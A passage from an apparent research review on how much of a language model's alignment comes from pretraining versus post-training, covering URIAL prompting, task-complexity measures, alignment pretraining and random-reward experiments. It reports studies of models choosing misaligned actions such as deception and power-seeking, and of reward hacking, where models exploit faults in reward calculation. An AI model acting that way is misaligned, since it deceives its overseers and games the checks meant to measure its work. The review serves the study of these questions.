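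To see what post-training changes, Lin and colleagues took answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and checked how the pretrained model ranked the chat model's token at every position. The token was the pretrained model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the other tokens were stylistic, such as "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry".

This method makes the change in safety look smaller than it is. The pretrained model was continuing text that the chat model had begun, and a refusal naturally follows an apology. A few changed tokens can therefore determine whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

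Lin and colleagues then tried to turn pretrained models into assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt (general instructions for the assistant) and a few example conversations before each question. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question in a simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B with ordinary examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
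| Llama 2 7B with examples similar to the question | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Llama 2 7B with URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B with URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Of the studies here, this comes closest to testing what happens without SFT, and its results fit the pretraining explanation well. A prompt of about a thousand tokens made the pretrained model roughly as helpful as the chat model and much safer than it was without the prompt. Mistral 7B with URIAL scored higher than the developer's fine-tuned version on every quality measured.

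However, the pretrained model was not safe by default, and neither was the much larger Llama 2 70B, which scored 1.50 for safety with the simple template. Ordinary examples hardly helped. URIAL's system prompt came from Llama 2 Chat, and one of its three examples showed how to answer a request for ways to torture a friend. Pretraining had given the model the ability to respond safely, but people had to specify that it should.

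#### How much information a model still needs

Critics have complained that the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is too vague to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make it precise with a measure they call task complexity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

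The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is then that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the experiments give upper limits.

Some of these limits are very low. The pretrained models solved less than 30% of GSM8K problems without adaptation, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter version needed about 5 million bits to reach its highest GSM8K score, while the post-trained version hardly improved with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach good performance that pretraining has already made reachable. They acknowledge that the post-training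 data included GSM8K training problems, which could explain part of the result.

Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they call the models "adapted" to avoid confusion with alignment in the safety sense. A program's length also does not measure its importance. If a model can either refuse a harmful request or comply with it, one bit is enough to select which it does.

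*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measures how much of an aligned model's behaviour, including safety, can be reproduced by changing only the base model's output layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Changing this layer was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but gaps remained in mathematics and truthfulness. Safe behaviour may therefore be easier to add to a pretrained model than mathematical skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no good reason to call only this kind of change superficial, and that it was an inefficient way to improve performance in their own tests.

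#### Changing the pretraining data

These studies all start from finished pretrained models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the pretraining data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act well. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios, such as designing their own successors.

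The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On textbook questions, which had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. After that, with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%, so the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25.

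This is the strongest evidence here that pretraining data can affect an assistant's alignment even after standard post-training, but it does not show that pretraining usually matters more than post-training. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data dealt mainly with toxicity and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power-seeking, so more relevant post-training data might have closed the gap. The starting rate of 45% is also hard to interpret, because a model that picks one of two options at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time.

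Documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker effect. They raised the misaligned rate from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and did not change it on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. The harmful effects of pretraining data therefore do not always persist, and Tice and colleagues suggest that such data may even make the behaviour easier to remove later.

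The timing of the good documents mattered little, and their content seems to have mattered more. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before SFT led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Other language models wrote the documents, including post-trained ones such as GPT-5 Mini, so some of the effect attributed to pretraining in this experiment may originally come from another company's post-training.

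#### Rewards without information

Random rewards also provide a way to isolate the starting model's contribution, because they contain no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

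The review describes three competing explanations. PPO-style clipping may strengthen Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Alternatively, the test problems may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to the strength of the model and report them in other model families too. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the second explanation. It found large gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen 3 8B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B, and traced the Qwen gains to memorized answers.

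A model that is better at mathematics also writes better answers to train on, which could make its training more effective. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rules out this explanation for two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B by training both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other had trained on 5 billion more in the next stage. The later checkpoint still gained more on average, and its results varied more, so the difference must lie in the models themselves.

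*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model already leans strongly towards the right kind of reasoning. The paper reproduced the gains from random rewards in Qwen with a narrow set of mathematics prompts, but OLMo 3's GSM8K score collapsed when that model trained on narrow mathematics prompts.

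These experiments show that the same training can bring out a skill in one model and damage it in another. They support the idea that training selects from what the model learned in pretraining, but only for mathematics. A model either can or cannot solve a problem correctly, whereas most pretrained models can produce both a polite refusal and a harmful answer.

### The case for post-training data

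The best evidence for the influence of post-training data comes from experiments that keep the pretrained model fixed and produce opposite behaviour by changing the examples. Bhatia and colleagues found that their models took on the stance of the SFT data. They estimate that 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers are neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca answers support the position. Liu and colleagues could give Llama 3.1 8B almost any political stance by changing the SFT mixture.

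The same is true of safety. Vicuna was far safer than Nous Hermes, although both began as Llama 2 13B. The two developers' methods may have differed in other ways, but the pretrained model can't explain this gap. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports that their findings on values extend to safety.

Results from experiments that change the base model are more mixed. Replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 3 8B hardly changed Tülu 2's safety score, as the data explanation predicts. But the safety data of Qin and colleagues reduced harmful answers far more on Llama than on Qwen, and the reward models of Christian and colleagues still showed differences from their base models after identical training. The data can determine the general direction in which training changes a model's behavior, while the base model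 affects the size of the change.

Reversing the labels is a more direct test. When Bhatia and colleagues did this with their synthetic pairs, DPO moved the models towards whichever side the labels favoured. PPO moved them very little either way, so good data are not enough with every algorithm and setting.

Defenders of the pretraining explanation can accept all of this. They can say that a model that has read arguments from all sides can already produce any of these stances, and the data merely selected one. The optimal-policy formula for PPO and DPO is equally consistent with this explanation and the data explanation, because it multiplies the probabilities of answers the reference policy could already give, and a large enough reward can make a very rare answer common.

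The disagreement is then partly about what it means to supply a behaviour. Pretraining supplies most of it if that means making the behaviour possible, but there is a much stronger case for the post-training data if it means determining which of several possible behaviours users will see. The second meaning usually matters more for alignment, since people already assume that an assistant can write a threatening letter and want to know whether it will.

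A sharper experiment would remove a behaviour from the pretraining data and then test how much SFT or preference data it takes to teach it. If a few examples were enough, pretraining would not have been necessary for that behaviour. Tice and colleagues came close by filtering out most text about AI. Their filtered model chose misaligned actions 31% of the time before post-training, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. But they did not vary the amount of post-training data, so the result can't show how much would be needed to replace what filtering removed.

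### Tests of shared training and coarse measures

If algorithms agree because they share an objective, labels and a starting checkpoint, they should still agree when the labels are reversed. But when the labels favoured opposition, only DPO shifted Llama 3 3B far, although its higher learning rate may account for much of this. These shared factors may still explain why the algorithms agree on ordinary preference data, which provides little training signal for changing a model's stance.

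The results without SFT are also mixed. When Saeidi and colleagues started from a pretrained Mistral 7B instead of its SFT version, the scores from their four losses differed much more on GSM8K, perhaps because of poor tuning, but slightly less on TruthfulQA.

There is good evidence that some common measures are too coarse. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics model solved far more GSM8K problems, but on those same problems GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers, many of which were wrong. An experimenter who saw only GPT-4o's preferences would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which data taught mathematics better.

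More demanding tests have also revealed differences between algorithms that looked similar. The algorithms that Janiak and colleagues compared differed far more in safety on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. PPO and DPO had nearly equal overall scores on Nectar but differed greatly in truthfulness. In the ten-language test by Qin and colleagues, however, the four losses still produced almost equally safe models on Qwen 3 8B.

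These tests suggest that pretraining gives a model a wide range of possible behaviours, and that the SFT and preference data largely determine which become normal. Algorithms look alike when their training data would change the model in similar ways and when the tests resemble the training prompts. None of the experiments varies all of these factors at once, so we can't assign a percentage of an assistant's alignment to each. By Lewontin's objection, such a percentage would probably mean little even if we could calculate it.

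### Agents, long training and larger models

Most of the algorithm comparisons cover chat or short mathematics problems, with models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning to train agents, which take long sequences of actions with tools and are rewarded for the outcome. Long training runs of this kind give a model many more opportunities to depart from its starting checkpoint. They could change both how much results differ between algorithms and how much of the model's behaviour survives from earlier stages.

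The study by Tice and colleagues has the same limits. Their models were too small for realistic tests with tools, so they measured which action a model picks when asked a single question, not what it does over a long task. They also left out reinforcement learning after DPO, and they could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds because of the cost of pretraining. They do not know whether the effect of the added documents would persist through longer or better-targeted post-training.

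Reward hacking, a particular concern in long training, means earning a high reward by exploiting a fault in how the reward is calculated, without doing the task as intended. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the outcome depends on the kind of fault, the model's existing tendencies, and the length and settings of the training run. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A model that is too weak to find an exploit cannot learn to use it, so a short run on a small model could make two algorithms look equally safe when a longer run on a stronger model would show a difference.
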